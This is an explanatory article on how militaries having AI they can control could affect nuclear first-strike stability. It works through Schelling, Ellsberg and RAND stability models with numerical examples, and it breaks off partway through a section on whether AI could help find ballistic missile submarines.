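# Nuclear stability and arms control when militaries have AI they can control

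## What controllable military AI and nuclear stability mean

Strategists call relations between nuclear-armed states stable when neither side has a reason to start a nuclear war or race the other to build weapons. Stability depends a good deal on hardware, such as which missiles could survive a surprise attack and how much warning their owners would get. It also depends on what leaders believe about that hardware. Artificial intelligence can affect both because finding hidden missiles, reading warning signals and planning attacks are largely problems of processing information.

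Controllable military AI does what its commanders want, which rules out the familiar worry that a machine will do something nobody ordered. Suppose the United States and China both have such AI throughout their armed forces when a crisis begins over Taiwan. China moves missile-carrying trucks out of their garrisons as a precaution. American AI detects the movement and starts tracking the trucks, as instructed. Chinese commanders can't be sure how good the tracking is, but they have to assume it is happening. Does either side now have more reason to shoot first than it would have had without the AI?

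### What control removes and what it leaves

Controllable AI here means AI that reliably carries out what its authorised human commanders intend. If both sides have it, no system fires a missile on its own, hides what it is doing from its operators, or resists being switched off. The dangers that come from the commanders themselves remain. They may want a war, or they may want peace but be terrified of the other side. They may be relying on outdated satellite images, or on a scene the enemy has staged for the satellite, and they may have only minutes to give an order.

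Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, call this kind of danger structural risk. They added it to the two categories most analysts used at the time, which were accidents, where a system misbehaves, and misuse, where someone uses a system to do harm. In structural risk, the technology works as designed and nobody abuses it, but it changes the situation so that competent, well-meaning people come under pressure to make dangerous choices. Their historical example is Europe's railways in 1914. On one reading of the First World War's origins, which historians still dispute, interlocking timetables pushed governments into fast, all-or-nothing mobilisation. Their main modern example is nuclear. If better sensing and data processing let one state track another's missiles and submarines, even a state with defensive aims has a motive to escalate early, and the fighting that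 follows might not involve AI at all.

This idea is older than AI. In 1961 Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin, two founders of arms control theory, wrote that the superpowers were "to some extent trapped by our military technology" (quoted in Gavin 2026, *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*). They meant that the weapons could cause a war neither government wanted.

Control also doesn't guarantee accuracy. If a commander asks an obedient system for the position of every enemy submarine, it will return its best estimate, which may be wrong. Control fails if an opponent breaks into the system and redirects it, but not if the opponent fools it with an underwater decoy that sounds like a submarine. The decoy misleads the commanders even though the system handles the sound as they wanted.

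In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that AI must never replace human judgement in authorising a nuclear launch. Shanahan (2025), a retired US Air Force general, welcomes that agreement in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* but thinks it overshadows a harder problem. He expects AI to spread through intelligence and conventional military systems whose output eventually reaches the people making nuclear decisions. This can cause problems even with a human firmly in charge. Errors in one model can pass into the next, people under stress tend to over-trust machines (automation bias), and a president may not even know that AI shaped the briefing. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) adds that commanders may receive algorithm-generated lists of options that leave out the more inventive ones.

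Present AI systems do not fully meet the assumption that militaries can control them. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites extensive evidence that adversaries can manipulate frontier models. As far as outsiders can tell, militaries have also not given AI the gravest nuclear tasks. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook, assumes that AI's main role in nuclear command is still support work, such as predicting maintenance needs and running training simulators, though secrecy makes this hard to check.

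AI that militaries can control could also improve nuclear stability. Shanahan lists better early warning, better monitoring of arms control agreements and safer warheads among the possible benefits. So assuming that militaries can control their AI doesn't settle whether it would help or harm stability.

### Deterrence and the forces behind it

Deterrence means dissuading an adversary from an action by convincing it that the action would bring too much harm in return or be too unlikely to succeed. Between nuclear powers, it depends on second-strike capability, which is a state's ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still inflict unacceptable damage on the attacker. The size of an arsenal before an attack matters less than what would be left afterwards. How much damage is unacceptable depends on what the attacker's leaders are willing to lose, so there is no fixed threshold.

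In a 2026 interview with the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, the security scholar Sam Winter-Levy pointed out that second-strike capability also limits what a stronger state can get by threats. The American economy is about fifteen times the size of Russia's, but the United States still can't push Russia very far on anything Russia's leaders consider vital, because Russia can always raise the risk of nuclear war.

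Counterforce attacks target an enemy's nuclear forces rather than its cities. A disarming strike is a counterforce attack meant to leave the enemy unable to retaliate meaningfully. Damage limitation is a more modest aim, which is to reduce the harm those forces could do without eliminating it. Disarming an enemy is much harder than limiting damage. Destroying nine-tenths of a force of 1,000 warheads would be an extraordinary military success, but the enemy would still have 100 warheads with which to retaliate.

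States try to protect their nuclear weapons from attack in several ways. One is to keep missiles in silos, which are underground launch tubes hardened with concrete. Silo locations are not secret, and the Arms Control Association's public fact sheet, *U.S. Nuclear Modernization Programs*, gives the home bases of the roughly 400 American silo missiles. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* explains that destroying a silo takes almost a direct hit, ideally with a nuclear weapon, and that silo missiles have the fastest reaction time and the communications that are hardest to disrupt.

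A mobile launcher is a vehicle that carries, raises and fires a ballistic missile. It is easy to destroy, but the attacker has to know where it will be when the weapon arrives. Russia and China rely on them. The United States has none, according to Winter-Levy, because Americans would not put up with nuclear missiles on their highways.

A ballistic missile submarine, or SSBN, is a nuclear-powered submarine that carries long-range nuclear missiles and hides underwater, where radar barely penetrates. Bombers have the advantage that commanders can call them back after takeoff, but on the ground they are easy to see and damage. In 2025, Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons, used drones to damage several of the strategic bombers in Russia's nuclear arsenal. Kristensen and Korda estimate that about 60 of these bombers remain, down from about 67.

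The estimates of Kristensen and Korda for January 2026 show how differently the three largest nuclear powers have spread their weapons.

| | United States | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warheads in the military stockpile | 3,700 | 4,400 | 620 |
| Of these, deployed on missiles or at operational bases | 1,770 | 1,796 | about 34 |
| Launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles | 400, in silos | 324, in silos and on vehicles | 475, at least 320 of them silos |
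| Ballistic missile submarines (missiles they can carry) | 14 (280) | 13 (208) | 6 (72) |
| Nuclear-capable bombers | 65 | 60 | 20 |

China's launcher count is higher than the American or Russian count, but some of its launchers may be empty. In its last published assessment, the Pentagon said only that China had loaded more than 100 missiles into its three new silo fields. Most Chinese warheads are also stored away from their missiles. American and Russian forces are far readier to launch. Russia's silo and submarine missiles are armed and can launch within minutes, according to *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026).

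The same technical advance would affect the United States, Russia and China differently. About 970 of the roughly 1,370 warheads on American ballistic missiles, or 71 per cent, are at sea. For Russia the figure is 704 of 1,596, or 44 per cent. Other things being equal, a breakthrough in finding submarines would hurt the United States most, while one in finding truck-mounted missiles would hurt Russia and China and leave American forces unaffected.

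### Three kinds of stability

Gavin traces the modern idea of stability to American strategists of the late 1950s, above all Schelling, Bernard Brodie and Albert Wohlstetter, though historians disagree about who had it first. Wohlstetter's 1959 article "The Delicate Balance of Terror" deeply influenced Schelling, who later recalled that "we did not want deterrence to be too 'delicate'". The Carnegie Endowment (2013), a think tank, observes that proponents of "strategic stability" have not agreed on a definition. Three narrower terms are more useful.

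First-strike stability means that force postures give neither side a reason to strike first in a crisis, or to think the other has one. The term comes from *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability* (Kent, DeValk and Thaler, 1988), a RAND Corporation study that compares how badly a side would fare by striking first with how badly it would fare by waiting and perhaps being hit. Crisis stability is broader and means that a crisis does not push leaders towards war, whether through calculation or error, fear and haste. Arms race stability means that neither side has a strong reason to build or field new forces in response to the other's.

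The definition of first-strike stability includes beliefs, and with AI they may turn out to be the larger part of it. If a country's submarines are safe but its leaders are convinced that the enemy's AI can see them, those leaders have the same motive to fire early during a crisis as leaders whose submarines really are exposed. In discussing AI, Rendall and colleagues note that fears of a first strike could be unjustified and still leave states quick to fire. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* likewise argues that both technical progress and beliefs about it shape how much risk states will accept in bringing AI into nuclear affairs.

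The same weapons can improve one of the three kinds of stability and weaken another. According to Kristensen and Korda, China's new silos and the early-warning system it is building appear to be meant to strengthen its second-strike capability. If China is confident that it can retaliate, it has less reason to panic in a crisis, which should improve first-strike stability. But the same build-up is part of the reason American officials have talked about putting more warheads on their own missiles, which could feed an arms race. They had not done so by the end of 2025, but the legal limit ended in February 2026, when New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range forces, expired.

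Kent and colleagues found that cutting the number of weapons alone does little for first-strike stability and may make it worse, because the type and basing of the forces matter more than the total. For example, if a treaty halved both arsenals and the two governments saved money by scrapping their submarines first, a larger share of the remaining warheads would be at locations the enemy knows.

First-strike stability and crisis stability can also conflict. If a state is ready to fire as soon as it detects incoming missiles (launch on warning), an enemy can't expect to destroy its missiles in their silos, so a disarming strike is less attractive. But the state's leaders have only minutes to decide, and a false alarm could start a war.

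Governments do not always want stability. In July 1961, with the Soviet Union threatening West Berlin, Schelling sent President Kennedy a memo proposing that any use of nuclear weapons be "a war of nerve", with targets chosen for the message that striking them would send. Paul Nitze, then a senior Pentagon official, later said of such exchanges that somebody would eventually decide the point was to strike first. Gavin takes the episode as evidence that the United States pursued stability and nuclear coercion at the same time, partly because it had promised to protect allies it could not defend with conventional forces. A government with similar commitments may find it useful to be able to threaten a rival's missiles, and if it can control its AI, the AI will help it do so.

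### Pre-emptive and preventive attack

A state makes a pre-emptive attack when it believes the enemy is about to strike. It makes a preventive attack because it expects the enemy to be stronger later, even if the enemy has no present plan to attack.

Controllable AI could give a state a motive for either pre-emptive or preventive war. Suppose American systems report, correctly, that Chinese launchers are leaving their garrisons and crews are fuelling missiles. A president who reads this as preparation for an attack has a case for pre-emption, though the crews may only be moving their missiles to safety. Now suppose that in a quiet year, when neither side is about to attack, Chinese analysts conclude that American AI will be able to track all their launchers within three years. Someone in Beijing could then argue for war on the grounds that China's position will never again be this good. Rendall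 and colleagues note that students of international relations since Thucydides have treated such shifts in power as a cause of war.

The remedies differ too. A phone call and a visible stand-down might head off pre-emption. They do nothing about a forecast.

### Three ways to remove retaliation

In the same 80,000 Hours interview, Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, described three ways a state could take away a rival's second strike. It could destroy the rival's forces, cut off the orders to fire, or intercept the missiles in flight.

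To destroy a country's nuclear forces, an attacker would have to find and hit the silos, missile trucks and submarines at nearly the same time. The attack would leave little room for error because each submarine carries so many warheads. An American ballistic missile submarine has room for 20 missiles, and Kristensen and Korda estimate that each missile normally carries four or five warheads, so a single surviving submarine would have about 80 to 100.

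Cutting the orders means attacking the nuclear command network (NC3) and leaving the weapons intact. NC3 consists of the sensors, communications and procedures through which leaders receive warning and send launch orders. Some parts of it depend on few people. According to Kristensen and colleagues, analysts believe that only three Russian officials hold the briefcases used to authorise a launch, and an order from Vladimir Putin needs the signature of one of the other two. The technical systems are more numerous, with more than 100 separate ones owned by the US Air Force alone, Shanahan writes. This gives an attacker many places to get in and the defender many ways to get a message out.

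Missile defences can try to intercept the missiles that survive a first strike. Defences that would fail against a full Russian salvo might cope with a few dozen warheads launched with poor coordination, so an attacker with better defences needs a less thorough first strike. An attacker can therefore combine partial successes on all three routes, and a defender has to worry about the combination even when each part looks inadequate on its own.

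Rivals that expect AI to threaten their nuclear deterrents are unlikely to wait until it does. The Institute for Law & AI argues that if advanced AI threatens deterrence, countries will adopt high-risk strategies to preserve their ability to retaliate, and that this is dangerous whoever leads in AI. One such strategy is automated launch, which Rendall and colleagues think might appeal most to weaker states that are losing ground. They cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent.

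## How the incentive to strike first is measured

Two governments that both want peace might each consider a pre-emptive attack only because each expects the other to strike. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether two rational governments could frighten each other into war this way, with each one's fear multiplying the other's. Schelling (1980) gives the full argument in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960. In his example, a householder meets a burglar downstairs, and both have guns. Both might be happy for the burglar to leave, but each may shoot because he expects the other to.

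### The threshold for striking first

Suppose a country suffers no harm if there is peace, harm C1 if it strikes first, and harm C2 if it strikes only after the enemy has attacked. Harm can be measured on any convenient scale. The country's government puts the chance of an enemy attack at q.

If it strikes, it pays C1 whatever the enemy was planning. If it waits, it pays C2 with probability q and nothing otherwise, so waiting has an expected cost of q × C2. Striking is the cheaper choice when

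q × C2 > C1, which is the same as q > C1/C2.

Daniel Ellsberg, then an economist at RAND, derived a more general version of this threshold. In *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (1960), he called it the "critical risk", the probability of enemy attack at which a government would be indifferent between striking and waiting.

Suppose C1 is 95 and C2 is 100. Striking first and suffering retaliation would be almost as bad as being struck first, so the threshold is 0.95, and striking makes sense only if a leader is nearly certain the enemy will attack. A leader who puts the chance of attack at one half should wait, because waiting has an expected loss of 50 and striking has a loss of 95. Now suppose better tracking lets the same country destroy most of the enemy's mobile launchers before they fire, and C1 drops to 40. The threshold falls to 0.40. A leader who still puts the chance at one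 half should strike, because the loss from striking is now 40 and the expected loss from waiting is still 50.

The incentive to strike first in this example comes entirely from damage limitation, and a cost of 40 would still be a catastrophe. Neither side has become more aggressive, and the tracking doesn't have to make a disarming strike possible.

Peace can also be costly. Ellsberg kept a separate term for the outcome without nuclear war and listed events that would make it worse, including losses in a limited war and uprisings at home. If peace costs C0, the threshold becomes (C1 − C0)/(C2 − C0). Suppose a government expects to lose a conventional war over Taiwan and rates that loss at 20. When C1 is 95, the threshold hardly moves, from 0.95 to 0.94. When C1 is 40, it falls from 0.40 to 0.25. A bad peace is therefore much more dangerous when a first strike would bring real relief. (The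 same term matters for preventive war, where the cost of peace is a weaker position in future.)

### How one side's threshold raises the other's fear

Chinese planners can calculate Washington's threshold as well as their own. If they learn that American tracking has cut the American threshold from 0.95 to 0.40, they know a US president now needs much less evidence of a Chinese attack before striking looks worthwhile. They should then raise their own estimate of q, even if nobody in Washington has considered attacking.

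Ellsberg analyzed a similar case from his own time, a proposal to put American missiles at fixed, unprotected sites in Europe. The missiles were slow to fire, and the Soviet Union could have destroyed them in a surprise attack, so they would have added little to American retaliation. But they would have made an American first strike more effective. That would have left the Soviet Union worse off if it struck second, lowering its threshold for striking first, and would have given Soviet leaders more reason to expect an American attack. AI that tracks enemy launchers is somewhat similar, because it is most useful to the side that strikes first. After an enemy attack, many of the launchers it was following will already have fired.

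Schelling found that the fear of attack does not feed on itself when both players are calm and fully informed. In his game, joint peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack is worth 0.5, suffering one is worth −0.5, and simultaneous attack is worth 0. Each side also has some chance of attacking for no good reason, and both sides know these chances. If the chance is 0.2 for each side, neither chooses to attack and the chance stays at 0.2. If it is 0.8 for one side, the other has reason to attack first. The first side can work this out, so both attack. Fear adds nothing to the danger unless one side's chance exceeds 0.5, and then war is certain.

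If real governments behaved at all like this, tracking could improve for years without any visible rise in the danger, until one improvement pushed a government past the tipping point.

The spiral returns once the players are nervous or their information is poor. A frightened householder is more likely to shoot, which frightens the burglar and makes him more likely to shoot too. Schelling showed that imperfect warning systems can have the same effect even on rational governments. If a government orders its warning crews to report an attack on less evidence, they will miss fewer real attacks but raise more false alarms. This can be a sensible trade if the government thinks an attack has become more likely. But its rival now faces a greater risk of an attack set off by a false alarm, and may loosen its own criteria in response. Both would be safer if they agreed to keep the criteria strict,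 but neither can observe what the other has told its crews, and satellites could not observe an alarm threshold set in software either.

Schelling concluded that a state can make itself safer by visibly reducing its own capacity for surprise attack, because its rival then has less reason to shoot first. He compared the two sides to distrustful business partners who each keep a padlock on a shared vault. If one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him. By this logic, the United States could benefit if Chinese launchers were harder to find.

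### RAND's index

Ellsberg's method required numbers for C1 and C2, but he didn't explain how to get them from real forces. Glenn Kent, a retired Air Force general, took up that problem at RAND in the 1980s with DeValk and Thaler. Their 1988 study compared forces on graphs. *First-Strike Stability*, a 1989 RAND report by Kent and Thaler, reduced the comparison to a single index. Kent describes the group's method in his memoir, *Thinking About America's Defense* (RAND, 2008).

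Analysts began by simulating a first strike. The attacker targeted the other side's nuclear forces in order of how much each warhead would be expected to destroy: submarines in port, then bombers on the ground, then missiles in silos. Submarine patrol areas and the airspace that bombers would fly out through came last. Attacking a patrol area took many warheads and might not hit a submarine, so the attacker often did better to skip it.

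The simulation calculated how many weapons each side would have left to use against the other's "value", Kent's term for assets including population, war industries and leadership. The group estimated the damage those weapons would do using curves that flattened as the best targets ran out. It estimated that 2,000 weapons could damage 80 per cent of American value but only about 55 per cent of Soviet value, which was less concentrated.

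The cost of a war to either side was

C = D(self) + λ × (1 − D(enemy)),

where D is the share of value destroyed and λ is the weight a government gives to damage it fails to inflict on the enemy. Kent set λ at 0.3. If each side lost 70 per cent of its value, the cost to each would be 0.70 + 0.3 × 0.30 = 0.79. The cost could fall to zero only if a side suffered no damage and destroyed the enemy completely, so war was never better than peace in this scheme.

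The group calculated C1 and C2 for both countries and multiplied the two ratios:

Index = (C1/C2 for the United States) × (C1/C2 for the Soviet Union).

Each ratio is the threshold from the simple model. An index of 1 means neither side would gain anything by striking first. An index of 0 means one side could strike first and lose nothing.

Some invented figures show how AI tracking would enter the calculation. Suppose that China would lose 95 per cent of its value in any nuclear war with the United States, and that the United States would lose 55 per cent if China struck first. If the United States struck first, it would lose 50 per cent without good tracking of Chinese launchers and 10 per cent with it. Using Kent's weight of 0.3:

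| | Without American tracking | With American tracking |
|---|---|---|
| American C1/C2 | 0.515/0.565 = 0.91 | 0.115/0.565 = 0.20 |
| Chinese C1/C2 | 1.085/1.100 = 0.99 | 1.085/1.220 = 0.89 |
| Index | 0.90 | 0.18 |

Most of the change comes from the American side. The Chinese threshold also falls, even though China's forces are the same and it loses 95 per cent of its value whatever happens, because China would lose the chance to do much damage in return if it struck second. This "use them or lose them" motive enters the formula only through λ.

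### What the calculations showed

Kent's group found that American and Soviet forces in the late 1980s were fairly robust. Even on ordinary peacetime alert, each side had enough survivable weapons that the other could not much reduce the damage to itself by striking first. Kent and Thaler (1990) agreed in *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses*, but expected competing nationwide missile defences to erode this robustness.

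Several of the group's results went against common opinion. Kent calculated that sending submarines to sea and moving mobile launchers out of garrison improved first-strike stability, because the enemy then had less to gain from attacking, although many people thought, and still think, that putting nuclear forces on alert makes war more likely. He recommended that both governments learn to see such moves early in a crisis as reassuring. The group also found that larger arsenals didn't necessarily reduce stability, provided enough weapons stayed out of the enemy's reach, and that a ban on mobile launchers would have reduced it. Another finding, which the group decided not to emphasise, was that some cheating on arms treaties could help. If each side knew that the other had extra missiles but not where they were, neither could target them.

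All of these results from the 1980s hold only if the enemy can't find the weapons. By Kent's reasoning, Washington should be relieved when Chinese launchers leave their garrisons at the start of a crisis over Taiwan. But if American AI can follow the launchers, dispersal protects them less and still looks like preparation for an attack. A good enough search system would likewise move submarine patrol areas up from the bottom of the attacker's list.

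*Costs of Strikes Between Vulnerable Missile Forces* (Canavan, 1997), a Los Alamos National Laboratory note, uses a simpler model that gives some sense of how sensitive the result is to kill probability, the chance that a warhead destroys the missile it is aimed at. The model has two equal forces of 1,000 missiles with three warheads each. C1/C2 is 1 at a kill probability of 0.4 and falls to about 0.25 at high kill probabilities, though it changes little between 0.6 and 0.8. The targets in the model are missiles at known locations, but finding a mobile launcher more reliably would also raise the chance of destroying it.

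Governments may not want a rival's forces to be safer, even if the index implies that they should. Kent recalls in the RAND memoir that around 1985 an American interagency group criticised one of his arms control proposals because it "allowed, and even encouraged" Soviet measures to make Soviet forces less vulnerable. The group removed this criticism only after vigorous protest. Kent also accepted that first-strike stability conflicts with protecting allies and with limiting damage, since any success in limiting damage lowers the index.

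### Weaknesses of the index

The weight λ is a guess about what leaders care about. Canavan points out that damage to oneself and damage to the enemy fall on different parties and have no common unit, so there is no strictly correct way to add them. He found that the choice of weight made little difference for 1,000 three-warhead missiles, where C1/C2 stayed near 0.6 as the weight varied. The choice mattered more for smaller forces and for single-warhead missiles.

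The choice of λ also matters in the invented Chinese example. With American tracking in place, raising λ from 0 to 1 increases the index only from 0.18 to 0.19 but lowers the Chinese threshold from 1.00 to 0.76. An analyst could therefore be confident about the index and still have little idea how close Beijing was to pre-empting.

Multiplying the ratios loses information too. Thresholds of 0.9 and 0.4 give the same index, 0.36, as thresholds of 0.6 and 0.6, even though the situations are different. Ellsberg thought that the interaction between the two sides' fears mattered most when both thresholds were low, which suggests that it would be worse if both sides had good tracking than if only one did. Kent used the index to compare sets of forces, not as an absolute measure of safety. The index also covers only two countries. *First-Strike Stability in a Multipolar World* extends the approach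 to every possible coalition of the major nuclear powers, which would be needed to analyze a crisis involving the United States, Russia and China.

A larger omission is q itself, since the index combines the two thresholds but doesn't include how likely either side thinks an attack is. A threshold of 0.40 may do no harm for decades if neither side puts the chance of attack above one in a hundred. Kent left q out on purpose. He assumed a deep crisis and looked only at whether the forces would make it worse. He assigned stress, ambiguous information and misread intentions to crisis stability, which he didn't think anyone could quantify.

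*Studying First-Strike Stability with Knowledge-Based Models of Human Decisionmaking* (Davis, 1989), another RAND report, defines first-strike stability more widely, as the likelihood that nobody launches a large nuclear attack over some long period, such as a century. That likelihood depends on how often crises occur as well as on what happens in them. AI that prevented some crises could therefore reduce the total risk even if it made the remaining ones more dangerous.

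Some analysts have used simulation to include much of the politics that Kent excluded. The Heritage Foundation (2026), a conservative American think tank, had OpenAI's GPT-5.1 generate scenarios of a conflict with China, one of which included a Chinese nuclear strike on Guam. Each run varied factors such as alliance cohesion, regime stability and appetite for risk. But the results depend on how a language model represents leaders' behavior in a nuclear crisis, and there is very little history to check that against. Davis accepted the same limitation for his own models. He wrote that nobody could validate them, so their main value was in making chains of reasoning explicit.

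### Desperate reasoning

Davis mainly complained that strategists paid too much attention to the vulnerability of weapons and too little to human behaviour. To find out how a leader might come to order a first strike, he began by writing plausible short stories in which one did, drawing on history, fiction and war games. He then compared the stories with research on how people make bad decisions.

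Most of the paths Davis found involved desperation and fatalism. The leader in these stories "feels compulsions more than he sees incentives". Davis identified a few dangerous ideas that kept coming up: that total war is inevitable and about to start, that the enemy will almost certainly strike first if we don't, and that striking second would be far worse than striking first, perhaps because it would remove the last chance of survival, however small.

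The second and third ideas are rough versions of q and C1/C2, but a leader in a crisis would not estimate them the way Kent did. Peacetime analysts tend to work with the expected case. Davis thought a frightened leader would give more weight to the worst case when rejecting an option, or to the best case when desperate for something that might work. People also ignore small probabilities, exaggerate the merits of the option they already favour, see their opponents as purely malevolent, and struggle to accept new information that contradicts their beliefs.

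Davis did see grounds for optimism, because political leaders are rarely intimidated by technical military calculations, many seek a range of advice, and staff procedures slow rash decisions. But he doubted that these restraints would always survive the stress of a nuclear crisis. Leaders might also delegate decisions to military commanders, who could see their job as carrying out the mission.

Controllable AI could make this kind of reasoning better or worse. Davis wanted staffs to prepare information displays that would defuse dangerous ideas as they came up, and an AI system could do this quickly, for instance by presenting evidence that an enemy's movements are defensive. But he also wanted leaders to be reminded repeatedly that a first strike couldn't save their country, which was true in 1989. If AI made substantial damage limitation possible, an honest adviser could no longer say that,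 and a desperate president who wanted to believe a first strike would save the country would have a calculation to support that belief.

### The terms that AI could change

Controllable AI could move each part of the threshold in either direction.

| Term | Changes that make a first strike more tempting | Changes that make it less tempting |
|---|---|---|
| C1, the cost of striking first | Falls if AI helps the attacker find and destroy the enemy's hidden weapons | Rises if AI helps the enemy hide them, move them or deploy decoys |
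| C2, the cost of going second | Rises if the enemy's AI could find one's own weapons and prevent retaliation | Falls if AI helps one's own weapons and communications survive |
| q, the estimated chance of enemy attack | Rises if the enemy has better tracking, or if AI misreads defensive movements | Falls if AI shows correctly that the enemy isn't preparing to attack |
| C0, the cost of continued peace | Rises if the enemy's AI threatens defeat in a conventional war or a lasting loss of power | Falls if AI strengthens one's conventional defences |

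A single system can affect several rows. American tracking of Chinese launchers would lower C1 for the United States and raise C2 and q for China. Decoys that defeated the tracking would reverse all three changes, and China could build them without American consent.

Ellsberg stressed that each of these terms is someone's estimate. If American commanders trust a tracking system that doesn't work, their estimate of C1 will be too low and they may strike when they shouldn't.

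## Can AI find ballistic missile submarines?

The United States deploys most of its missile warheads on submarines, so an attacker that could reliably find them would face much less retaliation for striking first. Most of the recent studies conclude that AI won't provide a reliable way to find them in the next twenty years or so. Russian and Chinese submarines are easier to find because they patrol smaller seas and have historically been noisier, but those seas are also easier to defend.

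### The stages of a hunt

A navy starts by searching, moving sensors through the area where the submarine might be. Detection means deciding that a signal stands out from background noise. Classification means working out whether the signal comes from a submarine or something else, such as a whale or a trawler. Localisation turns the signal into a position, usually with an area of uncertainty around it, and tracking keeps that position up to date. For a disarming strike, the attacker needs an accurate position for every submarine at sea at the same moment.

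Tracking is difficult because positions go out of date quickly. Suppose a navy loses contact with a submarine that can move quietly at 5 knots. After 24 hours the submarine could be up to 222 kilometres away in any direction, so the search area is about 155,000 square kilometres, roughly the size of England and Wales. After 48 hours the area is four times as large.

The circle can be divided into 100,000 cells of about 1.5 square kilometres each. If some future system could check all of them at once, and raised a false alarm in 0.1 per cent of empty cells, one look would yield about 100 false contacts and at most one real one. Any given contact would have less than a 1 per cent chance of being the submarine.

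A second look helps if it comes soon enough. After an hour, the submarine must be within about 9 kilometres of its old position, an area of about 170 cells. Only about 17 of the false contacts will have a new false alarm close enough to look like the same vessel moving. A third look an hour after that leaves about three. But if the looks are more than about 2.4 hours apart, each false contact will on average have at least one new false alarm within the distance a submarine could have travelled, and the number of false tracks will grow with each look.

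Real tracking systems have a similar threshold. *Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick, 2025) cites theoretical work showing that once false alarms are dense enough, a tracking algorithm can lose its targets even with unlimited computing power. Stefanick has worked on undersea warfare since 1985, and of the public sources used here, his article covers the problem in the most detail.

AI could help most by reducing false alarms. If better classification cut the false-alarm rate tenfold without missing more submarines, the first look in the example would yield 10 false contacts, and the looks could be up to seven and a half hours apart. That condition is hard to meet because setting any detector to filter out more noise also makes it miss more faint signals. AI can improve this trade-off, but Stefanick reports that published neural-network detectors still do worse as the signal weakens relative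 to the noise.

### What AI can add to each sensor

Passive sonar detects submarines by the sound of their machinery and propellers, which travels much farther underwater than light or radio waves. AI can help detect and classify submarines by picking out faint patterns that an operator or older software would miss. In *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"* (*International Security*, 2026), Sanchez examined the technologies that people most often expect to expose submarines, including quantum sensors, satellites and advanced acoustics. He found that only applying AI to passive sonar could improve detection, and that the improvement would be "evolutionary rather than revolutionary".

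Longer arrays of microphones and longer listening times make submarines easier to hear, but the ocean scrambles sound as it travels, which limits the gain from either. Stefanick reproduces a Chinese naval study of how far away American equipment could hear submarines in the Miyako Strait, a gap about 250 kilometres wide between Okinawa and the island of Miyako. For a slow submarine, the estimates were 1 to 6 kilometres for an array towed behind a ship and 5 to 63 kilometres for a large array on the seabed. For a fast one, they rose to as much as 49 kilometres for the towed array and 90 kilometres for the seabed array. Missile submarines can usually choose to go slowly. In 2009 a British and a French missile submarine, HMS *Vanguard* and *Le Triomphant*, collided in the Atlantic.

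Passive sonar gives the direction of a sound but usually not its distance. To work that out, a submarine trailing another has to manoeuvre and take bearings from several places, preferably moving faster than its target while staying quiet. Software can calculate the distance from those bearings, but it can't make the submarine faster or quieter.

Active sonar sends out a pulse of sound and listens for the echo. It can find a submarine that makes almost no noise, so it has become more important as submarines have become quieter. AI can help separate a submarine's echo from echoes off the seabed. But the pulse has to travel out and back, so a submarine can usually hear the sonar from much farther away than the sonar can detect the submarine, which gives it a chance to leave. Navies can partly get around this by putting the transmitter in one place and silent receivers in others (multistatic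 sonar), since the submarine's crew won't know where the receivers are.

A magnetic sensor detects the distortion a steel hull causes in the Earth's magnetic field. AI could help distinguish this distortion from natural variation, which would mainly be useful for confirming what a contact is. But the distortion weakens with the cube of distance, and sensors typically can't detect it beyond about one kilometre. Some proponents claim that quantum magnetometers could detect it at six kilometres. The signal at that range is 216 times weaker than at one kilometre, and Stefanick points out that a sensor sensitive enough to detect it would also be easy to fool with magnetic decoys.

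Radar might detect a deep submarine's wake, even though it can't detect the submarine itself. A moving hull leaves turbulence and underwater waves, which can spread upwards and slightly change the texture of the sea surface. Satellites with synthetic aperture radar, which builds a detailed image from many pulses, sometimes record these changes, and AI could search huge numbers of images for them. In a Chinese simulation that Stefanick cites, the chance of detection falls sharply when the submarine is slow or deep, or the wind is high. He found no evidence that a satellite radar could reliably detect missile submarines on patrol with few false alarms.

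Finding submarines with lasers is also difficult. Stefanick estimates that a satellite scanning for them would need about 2,000 laser pulses a second, with a total power of around 2 kilowatts. Clouds would still block the laser, and they cover between half and four-fifths of the Taiwan Strait on average. Even a short gap in coverage would enlarge the area where a submarine could be.

Fibre-optic cables on the seabed could also serve as microphones. An operator sends laser pulses down the fibre and measures the light that scatters back, which changes slightly when sound stretches the glass. City St George's, a university in London, published an article suggesting that existing cables might become a global listening array, and that by the 2030s the oceans might be as transparent as radar made the skies. AI would be valuable because a long cable produces far more data than people could review.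 But the cables are fixed in place, the returning light weakens with distance, and a quiet submarine can be heard only if it passes close enough.

Underwater drones could take sensors to the submarine instead. AI lets a drone navigate and choose where to search without constant instructions. Drones need this autonomy because physics limits how far and how fast anyone can communicate with them underwater, as Bruce Jones of the Brookings Institution told O'Connor (2026) for *Underwater arms race puts US naval supremacy at risk*. Energy also limits their range. A Chinese naval academy study calculated that a large drone with an improved power source could travel about 2,780 kilometres at 5 knots. That trip would take about twelve days, while missile submarines can stay at sea for months.

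A navy could have drones follow a submarine in relays, but a replacement would have to be within signalling range wherever the submarine went. Stefanick considers a patrol area of 10 million square kilometres and assumes that drones can signal each other from 10 kilometres away. That range is generous, and signalling that far would probably give the drones away. Even so, the navy would need about 100,000 drones in the water, plus those in transit or under repair. Smarter drones wouldn't reduce this number much unless they could also signal quietly over longer distances.

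### How long a search would take

Stefanick also works through a search by crewed attack submarines, which are nuclear-powered and hunt ships and other submarines. In this scenario, ten American attack submarines look for five Russian or Chinese missile submarines spread over 3 million square kilometres. Each missile submarine has its own region of 600,000 square kilometres, the Americans know the boundaries, and two attack submarines search each region. The attack submarines move at 10 kilometres an hour and detect anything within 10 kilometres on either side.

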